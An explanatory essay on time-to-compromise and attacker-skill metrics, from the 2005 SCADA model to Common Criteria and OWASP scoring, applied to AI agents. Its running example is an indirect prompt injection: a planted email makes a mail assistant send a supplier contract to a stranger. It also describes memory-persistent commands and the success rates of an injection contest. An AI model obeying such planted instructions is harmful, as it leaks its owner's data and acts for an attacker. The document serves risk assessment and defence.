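# Time-to-compromise and attacker skill as security risk metrics for AI agents

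## What the two metrics measure and what counts as a compromised agent

Time-to-compromise (TTC) and attacker skill are two measures of how hard a computer system is to take over. TTC is the time an attacker of a given skill needs to reach a stated level of control, and attacker skill is the attacker's expertise. Both come from ordinary computer security. *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005), a study of industrial control (SCADA) systems, defined TTC as the time an attacker needs to gain some level of privilege on some component of a system. The measures can also be applied to AI agents, which are language models connected to tools, data and credentials so that they can act as well as write text. But it is much less obvious what "gaining control" of an agent means.

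Both metrics help assess risk, which security practice usually treats as likelihood multiplied by impact. If a break-in has a one in ten chance of happening this year and would cost $50,000, the expected loss is $5,000. Time and skill affect the likelihood. An attack that takes weeks requires more resources than one that takes minutes, and it leaves more time for somebody to fix the vulnerability. Fewer people can carry out an attack that requires an expert. McQueen and colleagues stated, as a belief rather than a finding, that likelihood, and therefore risk, tends to fall as TTC rises. This doesn't account for whether anyone wants to attack the system, and a server that could be compromised in an hour may go untouched for years if it holds nothing valuable.

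Neither metric measures impact. An agent's impact depends on its blast radius, which is the damage it could do with its access if compromised. The same message can compromise two assistants in the same minute, but an assistant that can only read a canteen menu could do little damage.

### An agent and one bad message

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with American, Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies, lists an agent's parts as a language model, external tools, external data sources, memory, and a workflow for planning. The model chooses an action and a tool carries it out. Memory keeps text from one session for use in the next. The agent also has privileges, which are the actions it is permitted to take on other systems, and it proves its identity to those systems with secret keys or tokens.

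Suppose a work assistant of this kind can read its owner's mail and send mail in her name. One morning she asks it to summarise the messages that came in overnight. One of them, from a stranger, includes a paragraph telling the assistant to find the latest supplier contract and send it to an address given in the message.

That paragraph is an indirect prompt injection, a set of instructions planted in content that an agent reads while working for someone else. It can work because a language model receives the owner's request and the stranger's paragraph as the same kind of text, and cannot reliably distinguish a trusted person's instruction from data that contains an instruction. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) contrast it with direct prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker and types the manipulative text, rather than the victim. One poisoned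 web page or document can affect every user whose agent retrieves it.

Brodt and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, though people often conflate the two. Prompt injection places the attacker's instructions in the model's input. Jailbreaking gets the model past its own refusals or the limits its operator has set, and is needed only if the model would otherwise decline to follow those instructions. The mail assistant sends documents to business contacts every day, so the stranger may not need a jailbreak.

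Most attacks on computer systems take more than one step. An exploit chain is the sequence of weaknesses an attacker uses to get from first contact to the goal. In the mail case, the chain might consist of a model that treats mail as instructions, a permission to send to any address, and no one checking the message before it is sent. Chains matter for TTC because each link can take a different amount of time. In *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System*, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2006) drew chains as a graph whose nodes are attack stages and whose edges show the expected time for each level of attacker skill. Brodt and colleagues divide attacks on language-model applications into seven stages, from the injection itself to the final harmful action, and note that attackers may skip or merge stages.

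The assistant already has permission to use the mailbox, so it can act on the stranger's behalf without the stranger ever gaining access. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with less authority has manipulated into misusing its own authority.

### Where the clock stops

A TTC figure is meaningless without a defined end point, and the older literature uses different ones. McQueen and colleagues measured the time until the attacker gained a given privilege on a given component. Leversage and Byres (2008), in *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise*, measured the time until the attacker could "successfully impact" the target system. Getting administrator rights on a pump controller and stopping the pump are different events, possibly days apart.

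The end point is harder to choose for agents, because an attacker who uses an agent as a confused deputy can compromise it without gaining any privileges. The stranger in the mail example has the same privileges after the attack as before it. The end point therefore has to be something the agent does, and there are at least four candidates.

The mildest form of compromise is forbidden output, where the agent writes something it should not, such as an insult in the middle of a summary. Brodt and colleagues consider early attacks of this kind to have had limited security impact, since the forbidden information was generally available elsewhere. That is fair for a chatbot reciting dangerous recipes, but it somewhat understates the risk when an assistant's owner acts on what it writes. A false line in a summary, such as "the supplier has changed its bank details", can do harm even if the agent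 uses no tools.

The next step is the proposed call, in which the assistant drafts a message to the stranger's address, attaches the contract and asks its software to send it. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, models the control between the request and the tool as a gate that marks each proposed action as allow, review or block. If there is no gate, the proposal and the sending are a single event. If the decision is review, the TTC includes the wait until a person clicks "approve", so it depends partly on how carefully that person reads.

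Once the call is executed, the contract has gone. *LivePI* counts an attack as successful when it achieves the attacker's concrete goal, which is the end point closest to what most owners would mean by a compromise. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, which invites researchers to report such faults, also requires that the planted text trick the agent into a harmful action or a leak of the user's sensitive information at least half the time. Finding an attack that meets this threshold could take much longer than getting a first lucky success.

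The most serious end point is lasting control. Suppose the stranger's paragraph also tells the assistant to remember to copy all mail about contracts to a given address. Brodt and colleagues distinguish between an instruction that stays in the mailbox, which takes effect again only when a later request happens to retrieve that message, and one written into the assistant's long-term memory, which affects every session. An attacker who can also send new orders has something close to remote control of the assistant. Brodt and colleagues describe a demonstration from October 2024 in which instructions stored in ChatGPT's memory made it repeatedly fetch updated commands from a page on the code-hosting site GitHub. Testers writing on the legal-news site Mondaq in July 2026 reported gaining persistent, full control of a consumer assistant's backend through its ordinary chat window.

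A public contest with nearly the same set-up as the mail example shows how much the choice matters. For *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) built a simulated email assistant with a tool for sending mail. They invited people to write messages that would make it send a particular text to a particular address while its user asked for something else. Several types of detector tried to catch these messages. The main phase drew 370,724 submissions. The organisers recorded how the assistant responded to both the messages that detectors flagged and those they missed, so the same submissions yield several attack success rates (ASR, here the share of submissions in which the attacker succeeds).

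| What counts as success in the contest | Submissions | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant called the mail tool | about 41,000 | 11% |
| It called the tool with the right address and text | about 24,000 | 6.6% |
| It did so and no detector flagged the message | about 3,000 | 0.8% |

The contest's criterion was the strictest of these, and it makes sense if a flagged message never reaches the assistant. The middle row is more relevant to an assessor who can't rely on a detector. A reader who sees only "ASR" and a percentage, without the criterion, could misjudge the success rate by a factor of more than ten.

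Other tests define a successful attack differently. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) counts a success when the attacker's target string appears in an argument of a tool call, so an agent that only repeats the string in its text does not qualify. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes two rates for WASP, a benchmark of agents browsing simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. The intermediate rate counts agents diverted at any point towards the injected task, and the end-to-end rate counts agents that complete it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses the intermediate rate, "erring on the side of caution". This is the right choice for testing a defence, because a defence that allows no diversions, as the one in that paper did, also allows no completed attacks. But a TTC measured this way ends when the agent first strays, and the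 attacker may not have achieved anything by then.

*Meta-SecAlign* notes that an agent can make the attacker's malicious call and then go back and finish the user's task. The owner in the mail example may well still get a good summary.

### Elapsed time, labour and expert time

Fixing the end point settles when the clock stops. There remains the matter of which clock, and three are in common use.

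Elapsed time is the calendar time between the start of the attack and the end point. Attacker labour is the number of hours that people spend on the attack. McQueen and colleagues had to distinguish the two when they looked for a typical attack time. Experiments by the security researcher Erland Jonsson suggested that a team of two amateurs needed about four hours on average, but this could have meant four hours in total or four hours each, for a total of eight. McQueen and colleagues "somewhat arbitrarily" chose eight, partly because another expert had estimated that an attack would take days.

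Their model could live with the ambiguity because it treated TTC as a measure of effort and assumed that the attacker expends effort at a uniform rate. Under that assumption labour and elapsed time rise together. A planted message breaks it. Say the stranger spends twenty minutes writing on Friday at six in the evening, the owner asks for her summary on Monday at nine, and the contract leaves within a minute. The elapsed time is 63 hours, nearly all of it waiting, while the labour is twenty minutes. From the assistant's reading of the message to the harm there is under a minute, and that minute is all a defender has if nobody looked at the message over the weekend. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, observe that an injection may come hours or days before the event that triggers it. (They also use the abbreviation TTC for "time-to-contain", the time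 a defender needs to stop an incident. A low figure is good news there and bad news here.)

When an AI system does part of the attacker's work, human-expert time is the time a skilled person would have needed for the same task. Suppose the stranger has an AI system draft and try out variants of the message, and it finishes in ten minutes a job that would have taken a specialist two working days. The human-expert time is sixteen hours. This number is useful for describing how difficult a task the AI system can manage, but reading it as a TTC would overstate how long the attack took by almost two working days.

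### The skill an attacker has and the skill an attack needs

"Skill" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean attacker skill, which is a person's expertise, or skill required, which is the least expertise with which an attack succeeds. Risk rises with attacker skill but falls as the skill required increases, because fewer people can carry out the attack. A rating of "high skill" could therefore indicate either more or less risk unless it specifies which meaning applies.

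McQueen and colleagues sorted attackers into four skill levels, from novice to expert. Separately, they had an expert judge what level of skill it took to exploit each of 20 known software vulnerabilities. A novice could exploit three of them, while nine required an expert.

The skill an attack requires is harder to observe than the skill of the attacker. When a team of specialists breaks into an agent, their success gives only an upper bound on the skill required, because less skilled attackers might also have succeeded. It is just as easy to underestimate the skill required when the attack message is plain, because a plain message may still have been hard to find. One winning message in the contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues reads like a note from a harried colleague who wants a confirmation sent and promises pizza and beer in return. Anyone could have typed it, but fewer than one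 in a hundred submissions to the contest succeeded from end to end.

AI assistance affects these quantities unequally. A person who uses an AI system to write an attack needs less expertise to do so, but does not become more expert. In *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, Koch (2026) calls the wider effect "attack compression", a reduction in the time, skill, cost or coordination that an attacker needs for a step of an intrusion. The paper combines agency assessments, industry reports and earlier research, and contains no new measurements.

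Koch also separates the AI system as the attacker's tool from the agent as the attacker's target. A tool is measured by how much it shortens the attacker's work, and a target by how long it takes to compromise. One attack can involve both. After their contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues had one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, write 500 new attack messages from a catalogue of techniques distilled from human entries. Ninety of them worked against GPT-5.4-mini and ten against GPT-5.2. The model that wrote the messages supplied skill that a human attacker might have lacked, while the difference in successful attacks came from the targets.

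Koch's scheme also includes the risk that an organisation's own agent does damage because its goals are vague or it has too much autonomy. TTC and attacker skill do not apply to that case because there is no attacker.

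## The original time-to-compromise model and how it is calculated

In April 2005, a risk team at Idaho National Laboratory had to estimate how much safer a small industrial control system, CS60, had become after engineers tightened its security. Testers had reviewed the system before and after the changes, so the team had vulnerability counts from both reviews, but it could not run its own experiments. McQueen and colleagues wrote their model to convert such counts into a length of time. The model's inputs for each component are the attacker's skill level and the number of known vulnerabilities that would give the attacker the desired privilege.

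### Three ways into a component

The model divides an attacker's work into three processes, each with its own average duration.

In Process 1 the attacker already has an exploit (code or a technique that takes advantage of a vulnerability) that works against the component. The attacker tunes it, runs it and always succeeds. This takes one working day on average, for novices and experts alike. The probability that the attacker is in this position is

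P1 = 1 − exp(−Vm/k)

where V is the number of known vulnerabilities on the component, m is the number of exploits the attacker has ready, and k is the number of known vulnerabilities anywhere. The team set k at 9,447, the number of distinct entries in a public database called ICAT. If the attacker's exploits are scattered at random over all known vulnerabilities, Vm/k is the average number that fall on this component, and exp(−Vm/k) is the chance that none do.

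Process 2 applies when the component has known vulnerabilities but the attacker has no exploit ready for any of them. The attacker picks a vulnerability at random and tries to find or write an exploit for it, moving on to another if that fails. Each try takes 5.8 days, which was the average gap between the announcement of a vulnerability and the appearance of exploit code in a 2004 report by the security company Symantec. The expected duration is therefore

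t2 = 5.8 × ET

where ET is the expected number of tries. To calculate ET, let AM be the number of the component's vulnerabilities that an attacker of this skill can use. The first pick works with probability AM/V. If it fails, V − 1 vulnerabilities remain and the second pick works with probability AM/(V − 1), and so on. ET is the sum

ET = 1·p1 + 2·p2 + 3·p3 + …

where p1 is AM/V, p2 is (V − AM)/V × AM/(V − 1), and each later term is the chance that the attacker first succeeds on that try. When AM is a whole number, the sum simplifies to (V + 1)/(AM + 1). An attacker who can use four of 19 vulnerabilities needs 20/5 = 4 tries on average, or about 23 days.

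Process 3 is the search for new vulnerabilities. The attacker may look for them or wait for somebody else to publish one. Its expected duration is

t3 = (V/AM − 0.5) × 30.42 + 5.8

The average gap between new vulnerabilities on a component is 30.42 days, a twelfth of a year. V/AM is the number of new vulnerabilities that must appear before the attacker is able to exploit one. The formula subtracts half a gap because the attacker starts, on average, midway between two discoveries, and then adds 5.8 days for the exploit.

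The expected time-to-compromise combines all three:

T = t1P1 + t2(1 − P1)(1 − u) + t3u(1 − P1)

Here t1 is one day and u = (1 − AM/V)^V is the probability that none of the known vulnerabilities is usable. If there are no known vulnerabilities, u is 1. New vulnerabilities appear all the time, whatever the attacker is doing, but the team counted them only when the other two routes had failed. It argued that this was a good approximation because new discoveries are so spread out over time that they rarely arrive first.

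The formula is slightly inconsistent because ET uses AM as an exact count, so some vulnerability always works eventually, while u is calculated as if each vulnerability might fail independently. This makes no difference for experts, who can use every vulnerability, but it matters more for novices.

Skill enters through two numbers.

| Skill level | Exploits ready to use (m) | Share of vulnerabilities usable (AM/V) |
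|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50 | 15% |
| Beginner | 150 | 30% |
| Intermediate | 250 | 55% |
| Expert | 450 | 100% |

The novice's 50 exploits were the ones that Metasploit, a free attack toolkit, offered in trivially easy form. The other values of m are based on a guess that the number of ready exploits grows exponentially with skill, though the chosen numbers do not quite fit that pattern. The shares come from the expert, who sorted 20 vulnerabilities by the exploit code available for each. A novice could exploit a vulnerability if it needed no code or the code was trivial to use. A beginner could use code that was easy to get and looked easy to understand. Code that was obscure, incomplete or hard to get working required an intermediate attacker, and an expert could exploit a vulnerability even if no ready code existed.

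### An expert against 19 vulnerabilities

The most vulnerable component of CS60 had 19 known vulnerabilities that would give an outside attacker full control of it. For an expert, Vm/k is 19 × 450 / 9,447, or 0.905. Since exp(−0.905) is 0.405, P1 is 0.595, so the expert has about a 60% chance of already having a suitable exploit.

If not, the expert can use any vulnerability on the list, so ET is 1 and t2 is 5.8 days. For the same reason u is zero and the last term drops out. This leaves

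T = 1 × 0.595 + 5.8 × 0.405 = 2.94 days

The same calculation shows that an expert's time depends little on the number of vulnerabilities, as long as there is at least one. It is 3.8 days with 11 vulnerabilities and 5.6 days with one, because the expert then almost always has to write an exploit but still needs just one try. With no vulnerabilities, it is 21 days. Fixing 18 of the 19 vulnerabilities would therefore add less than three days to the expert's time, and fixing the last one would add more than 15.

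### What the improvements to CS60 achieved

The scanning program Nessus found 154 holes in the original system and 21 in the improved one, a reduction of 86%. On the most vulnerable component, labelled APPS1, the number of vulnerabilities fell from 19 to 11, a reduction of 42%. The model gave these times for APPS1, in days:

| Skill level | Original system | Improved system | No known vulnerabilities |
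|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 55.5 | 79.1 | 193.4 |
| Beginner | 13.2 | 15.2 | 92.0 |
| Intermediate | 6.5 | 7.6 | 45.9 |
| Expert | 2.9 | 3.8 | 21.0 |

McQueen and colleagues reported that TTC had increased "by only 13% to 30%", depending on skill. Those percentages match one minus the ratio of the old time to the new, which is a measure of risk reduction. The times themselves rose by between 15% (for beginners) and 43% (for novices). The table also lists 55.5 days for a novice attacking the original system, but the published formula gives about 34. The formula comes within about a tenth of a day of the other three figures in that column.

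The gain is far smaller than 86%, whichever percentages one uses. An attacker can choose where to enter, and most of the vulnerabilities the engineers removed were on components an attacker did not need to touch. The path through APPS1 was the quickest both before and after the improvements. The benefit on APPS1 itself was limited because, as the expert's case shows, losing some vulnerabilities inconveniences an attacker but adds little time as long as a few usable ones remain.

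McQueen and colleagues compared this with two cruder measures. The first counts vulnerabilities. By that measure, the engineers had achieved an improvement of 42% or 86%, which McQueen and colleagues thought too optimistic. The second treats a system as open to attackers if it has any known vulnerability. By that measure, the engineers had achieved nothing, because some known vulnerabilities remained. The researchers thought this too pessimistic, though they saw some merit in it if the attacker was highly skilled and determined to get into that particular site.

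Because TTC depends on how many exploits attackers have ready, the original paper also suggests, oddly, that publishing false exploits or restricting the publication of real ones could in theory lengthen TTC.

### The compromise graph

Gaining control of APPS1 may be only one of several steps toward the attacker's goal. In their 2006 paper on CS60, McQueen and colleagues mapped the whole route in what they called a compromise graph. It starts from a node at which the attacker knows nothing about the system. Reconnaissance leads to a launch node, and breaching the perimeter leads to a node for user or administrator privileges on a particular machine. Further edges represent moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges on the same machine, and doing the final damage. The length of an attack path is the sum of the lengths of its edges, and the team treated the shortest path as the riskiest.

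The main targets in CS60 were its remote terminal units, which control physical equipment in the field. The shortest path to controlling one was 5.9 days for an expert, made up of one day of reconnaissance, 2.9 days to take over APPS1 and two days to work out how to command the unit.

Only the middle figure comes from the vulnerability formula. The team set reconnaissance at one day for every attacker. It set the last step at two days for an expert, 10 for an intermediate attacker, 60 for a beginner and 90 for a novice, based on a project in which the laboratory's researchers had developed similar exploits. The improvements to CS60 did not affect these two steps, which in some cases make up most of the total time. For example, a beginner needed about 74 days to reach the terminal units in the original system and about 76 in the improved one.

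To convert TTC into risk, McQueen and colleagues assumed in their 2006 paper that the probability of a successful attack is inversely proportional to TTC. The reduction in risk is then one minus the ratio of the old TTC to the new one. It ranged from 2.6% to 13.9% for control of the terminal units, and from 11.4% to 29.1% for a denial-of-service attack, whose last step takes only a day. They acknowledged that nobody knew how a longer TTC affects attackers' behaviour, and they chose inverse proportion partly because it made the formula simple. The graph also assumes that the attacker sees the whole system after one round of reconnaissance, and that break-ins on two machines are independent even when both have the same vulnerability. Exploiting a flaw on one machine therefore doesn't reduce the estimated time to exploit it on the next.

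### Where the numbers came from

The one-day figure for a ready exploit rests partly on experiments in which people broke into computers. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used the data to divide an attack into three phases. Attackers first learn about the system, then try standard methods, and finally have to invent new ones. Jonsson and Olovsson expected most successes in the standard phase, where the times between breaches appeared to follow an exponential distribution. Under that distribution, the chance of a breach in the next hour stays the same however long the attacker has been trying. Engineers use the same distribution for equipment failures, so the result suggested that the mathematics of reliability might also work for security.

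*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot study for this kind of experiment. The target was a working university network of 22 Sun workstations and a file server, with no deliberately planted weaknesses. The attackers were final-year computer engineering students with a particular interest in computers. They had ordinary user accounts and physical access to the workstations, which gave them a considerable advantage over an outsider trying to reach CS60 through the internet. If attackers in the later experiments had the same access, a mean taken from those experiments is a weak basis for estimating how long an outsider would take.

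Olovsson and colleagues also doubted that time was the right measure, because a year in which nobody attacks a system is no evidence that it is secure. They wanted a measure of effort that would combine the attacker's time with education, skill, experience and money, and one aim of the pilot was to explore how to combine them. The Idaho model avoids this problem by giving a separate time for each skill level.

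Other inputs have less evidence to support them. The gap of 30.42 days came from data on vulnerabilities in operating systems, not industrial controllers. McQueen and colleagues said they had not validated the times for CS60, the shapes of the distributions for the first two processes, or the numbers of exploits assigned to each skill level. They also said it was incorrect to assume that exploits are spread evenly over vulnerabilities, since attackers are more likely to have exploits for widely used software. They claimed that the results were sensible, with TTC falling as skill or the number of vulnerabilities rose, but this is a weak test because they built the formula to behave that way.

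In *Quantitative Risk Reduction Estimation Tool for Control Systems*, a paper on turning the method into software, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2006) wrote that it was "simply unknown" how to convert a count of vulnerabilities into a probability of compromise. A year later, Boyer and McQueen (2007) went further in *Ideal Based Cyber Security Technical Metrics for Control Systems*. They judged that the earlier methods needed simplifying assumptions that do not hold in general, and that nobody could yet credibly estimate cyber risk for a real control system, because the systems are too complex and the adversary is intelligent and unpredictable. They proposed simpler measurements instead. One was still a time, the number of days needed to crack the weakest password, but a tester could measure it directly with a cracking program.

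So within two years, two of the model's four authors had largely given up on it for estimating risk. It remains useful for comparing two versions of one system under the same assumptions, but its figures in days should not be read as forecasts.

### Later versions

Other researchers kept the idea but replaced parts of the calculation. Leversage and Byres wanted a mean time-to-compromise that managers could use to compare security measures by cost. They divided the target's network into zones and described the attacker's progress through each using a model from biologists' work on predator behavior. They then used a Markov chain, in which the next step depends only on the attacker's current state, to identify the likely attack strategies, and an algorithm to estimate the time spent in each state. The result is an interval for an attacker of a given skill. They also accounted for how often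 administrators review access rules, so the estimate could reflect good maintenance as well as fewer vulnerabilities.

*The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* (Zieger, Freiling and Kossakowski, 2018) aims to correct mathematical and methodological flaws in the original model. Its metric, β-TTC, replaces the four skill levels with a continuous range from novice to expert, described by a beta distribution. It also uses data from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates how easy a vulnerability is to exploit and how much harm it can do. The original model treated 19 trivial vulnerabilities the same as 19 very difficult ones. Zieger and colleagues tested β-TTC on the vulnerability database of a national computer emergency response team and concluded that its predictions were more realistic.

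*Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities* (Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt, 2022) returned to industrial control systems. It kept the three processes and the formula that combines them but updated the inputs. It set k at 2,740, the number of vulnerabilities in a database specific to such systems. The time to write a new exploit ranged from six days for an expert to 37 for a novice, whereas the original used 5.8 days per try for all attackers. For an attack on the access controls of an operator's display panel, the updated model estimated 5 days for an expert, 15 for an intermediate attacker, 97 for a beginner and 3,594 for a novice.

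The last figure, nearly ten years, is doubtful. Almost all of it is time spent waiting for new vulnerabilities. Vulnerabilities of this type appeared about every 322 days, and the model assumes that a novice can use only one in 20. That share comes from assigning novices the vulnerabilities with the lowest CVSS exploitability scores. But a higher score means that a vulnerability is easier to exploit, and Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt's own formula for Process 1 follows that convention, so they appear to have given novices the hardest vulnerabilities. If the order were reversed, novices could use about half of the vulnerabilities, and the same formula would give roughly 36 days.

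Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt's evaluation would not have caught an error like this. They ranked six attack scenarios by TTC and compared the order with another team's ranking by frequency of success. The rankings agreed only loosely, with a rank correlation of about 0.4, and the other team had also calculated its frequencies from a model. Seventeen years after the original model, Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt reported that data on how long real attacks take was still not readily available, and suggested timing the participants in hacking competitions.

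### Applying the model to an agent

Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt note that their metric cannot cover social engineering, the manipulation of people, because it does not exploit a vulnerability listed in a database. The metric cannot cover indirect prompt injection for the same reason. In the mail example from the previous section, the stranger's paragraph manipulates the assistant much as a fraudulent phone call manipulates a clerk.

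An assessor applying the 2005 model to that assistant would have trouble choosing V, and the estimated time for an expert to compromise the same assistant would depend on that choice. If no database entry applies, V is zero and the estimate is 21 days. If the assessor counts one vulnerability, the language model's tendency to treat mail as instructions, the estimate is 5.6 days. If the assessor counts every wording that would work separately, V has no obvious limit and the estimate approaches one day.

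One day is also the shortest time the formula can produce, since that is how long a ready exploit takes, but the stranger wrote the paragraph in twenty minutes. An assessor could replace the day with minutes, but the other constants are harder to convert. The 5.8 and 30.42 days reflect how quickly people wrote exploit code and found new software flaws around 2004, and there is no obvious equivalent for finding a persuasive sentence.

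Process 1 also assumes that a suitable exploit always works. A planted message can succeed against an agent on one run and fail on the next, which is one reason to measure attacks on agents in attempts as well as in time. The skill table lists 50 exploits that a novice can use without help, and an AI system that writes attacks would raise that number without making the novice more skilled.

The compromise graph is easier to adapt, because its edges can be measured in minutes and a step such as "wait for the owner to ask for a summary" can have its own edge. The open-door measure that McQueen and colleagues found too pessimistic for CS60 may also suit the mail assistant better than their formula. The stranger needs only one wording that works, and could still get the contract if a filter blocked 18 of 19 such wordings.

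## How security standards grade attacker skill and effort

The 2005 model converts attacker skill into a number of days, which assessors who follow general security standards seldom do. They match a description of the attack to a list of levels, each with its own points or grade. This takes much less data, which helps when assessing AI agents, whose vulnerabilities are hard to count. But the standards define "skill" differently, so rating the attacker as an expert can make a system look safer under one standard and riskier under another.

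### Common Criteria attack potential

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems. Its evaluators measure the total effort an attack needs, called attack potential. The scheme's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) sets out the calculation. According to Common Criteria's *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2024), the corresponding ISO text (ISO/IEC 18045) has the same content.

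The evaluator scores the attack on five factors and adds up the points.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | No more than a day 0, a week 1, a fortnight 2, a month 4; then 3 extra points for each of the next three months and 2 for each of the two after that, which makes 17 at half a year; anything longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
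| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time covers noticing a possible weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Expertise is general skill with products of this type. A proficient person knows how they behave, while an expert also understands the underlying algorithms and can devise new attacks. Knowledge is specific to the product, and ranges from what anyone can read on the internet to secrets that only a few of the developer's staff know. The window of opportunity depends on how much access the attack requires. It is rated easy if the attack needs access for less than a day, and moderate if it needs less than a month. If the attacker cannot get enough access, the attack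 counts as not exploitable, whatever its other scores.

A total of 0–9 is Basic, 10–13 Enhanced-Basic, 14–19 Moderate, 20–24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. A higher total means a harder attack. A product that claims the top level of resistance must withstand every attack scoring up to 24, so it fails if a single attack at 21 points succeeds. A product fails at every level if an attack scoring nine points or fewer succeeds.

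Adding the points together weighs the factors against each other. Needing an expert instead of a layman adds six points, more than one month of work adds but less than two months add. Common Criteria describes the values as "not mathematically proven" and says they may need adjusting for particular technologies. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published one such adaptation in 2025, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes*.

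In the methodology's worked example, users log in with a pass number of at least four digits, none repeated. Excluding simple runs such as 3456 leaves 5,026 four-digit numbers. A lock-out feature limits an attacker to about one guess a minute, so guessing takes 42 hours on average. The example gives this attack one point and labels it "not rated", on the grounds that it falls below Basic. But the table starts Basic at zero, and 42 hours with easy access should score two points. The error is harmless at the bottom of the scale, but on a more complicated attack two evaluators could easily differ by a point or two, which would change the grade near a boundary.

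### The mail assistant under Common Criteria

In the mail example, the stranger spent twenty minutes on his paragraph. He needed no expertise, inside knowledge or equipment, and anyone can send mail to the owner, so every factor scores zero. The 63 hours between sending the message and the Monday-morning summary probably don't count, because the definition of elapsed time concerns the attacker's work. Including them would add one point.

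Now suppose the developer has trained the assistant to resist instructions in mail. An expert practises on a separate copy of the assistant, using a purpose-built program to generate variant wordings, and after ten days finds one that still works. She then posts it on a public forum.

| Factor | Original assistant | Hardened assistant, finding the wording | Hardened assistant, reusing it |
|---|---|---|---|
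| Elapsed time | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Expertise | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 0 (Basic) | 12 (Enhanced-Basic) | 0 (Basic) |

If the expert had no copy and had to send her trial messages to the owner's mailbox, the window of opportunity would add four points, for a total of 16, which is graded Moderate. So the grade depends partly on whether attackers can obtain the same assistant and practise in private.

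The methodology doesn't make clear whether the hardened assistant should be rated 12 or zero. Its definition of elapsed time includes the search for the weakness, which supports 12. But it also assumes that finding a vulnerability produces a step-by-step script for attacking other copies of the product, and it describes how people create and freely share attack tools that require little expertise, which supports zero. The most sensible reading is probably that the assistant rates 12 until the attack's wording is public and zero afterwards, so its grade can drop suddenly without any change to the assistant. The same can happen to ordinary software, but a vendor can usually patch a specific flaw, while blocking one wording may leave paraphrases that still work.

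The time scale also starts at a day, so an attack that takes one minute gets the same score as one that takes 23 hours. An attack that takes less than a day and needs only public knowledge, standard equipment and unlimited access scores at most eight points, which is still Basic, even if it takes experts in several fields. Many differences between agents would not affect the score.

The basic model also leaves out luck, although an evaluator may cite an attack's reliance on unlikely chance occurrences to justify a different rating. A message that works once in a hundred tries shouldn't count as relying on unlikely chance if the attacker can send it to a thousand mailboxes.

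The last gap is that the table doesn't specify whether an AI system that writes the message counts as expertise or equipment. Simple scripts and downloads count as standard equipment, so a layman with a public chatbot would presumably score zero where an unaided expert scores six. Under Common Criteria, the factors are expected to substitute for one another in this way, and the lowest-scoring combination determines the exploitation rating.

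### OWASP and the meaning of "skill level"

The *Risk Rating Methodology* from OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, starts from likelihood multiplied by impact. The tester estimates likelihood by scoring eight factors from 0 to 9 and averaging them. Four factors describe the group of likely attackers and four describe the vulnerability. Higher scores mean an attack is more likely, so the scale runs in the opposite direction to Common Criteria's.

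Here are reasonable scores for the original mail assistant, assuming that the likely attackers are opportunistic fraudsters.

| Factor | Range of options | Choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill level | No technical skills (1) to security penetration skills (9) | Some technical skills | 3 |
| Motive | Low or no reward (1) to high reward (9) | Possible reward | 4 |
| Opportunity | Full access or expensive resources needed (0) to none needed (9) | None needed | 9 |
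| Size of group | Developers or system administrators (2) to anonymous internet users (9) | Anonymous internet users | 9 |
| Ease of discovery | Practically impossible (1) to automated tools available (9) | Easy | 7 |
| Ease of exploit | Theoretical (1) to automated tools available (9) | Easy | 5 |
| Awareness | Unknown (1) to public knowledge (9) | Public knowledge | 9 |
| Intrusion detection | Active detection (1) to not logged (9) | Logged without review | 8 |

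The scores add up to 54 and average 6.75. OWASP counts anything below 3 as low, from 3 to below 6 as medium, and 6 or more as high, so the likelihood is high.

The tester scores impact in the same way. Losing one important contract scores 6 for confidentiality. Integrity and availability score 1 each, because there is no option for "no loss". The last technical factor, accountability, depends on whether anyone can trace the attacker's actions to an individual. This is hard to score for an agent, because the mail log would name the owner as the sender. The stranger's address might still be traceable, which suggests a 7. The average is 3.75, or medium, and OWASP's matrix combines high likelihood with medium impact into high severity. A tester who knew what the loss would cost the business should use that instead of the technical score.

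Installing a detector would lower the intrusion detection score from 8 to 1 and the likelihood to 5.875, making both the likelihood and the overall severity medium. But the option is described only as "active detection in application", so a poor detector gets the same score as a good one. In the public email contest described earlier, about one in eight of the messages that fully controlled the assistant's mail tool got past every detector.

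The two schemes treat skill in opposite ways because OWASP scores the attacker's skill, while Common Criteria scores the skill an attack requires. If professional intruders replace the fraudsters, the OWASP skill score rises from 3 to 9 and the likelihood from 6.75 to 7.5. Under Common Criteria, an attack that needs an expert gets six more points than one a layman can manage, and so counts as less of a threat.

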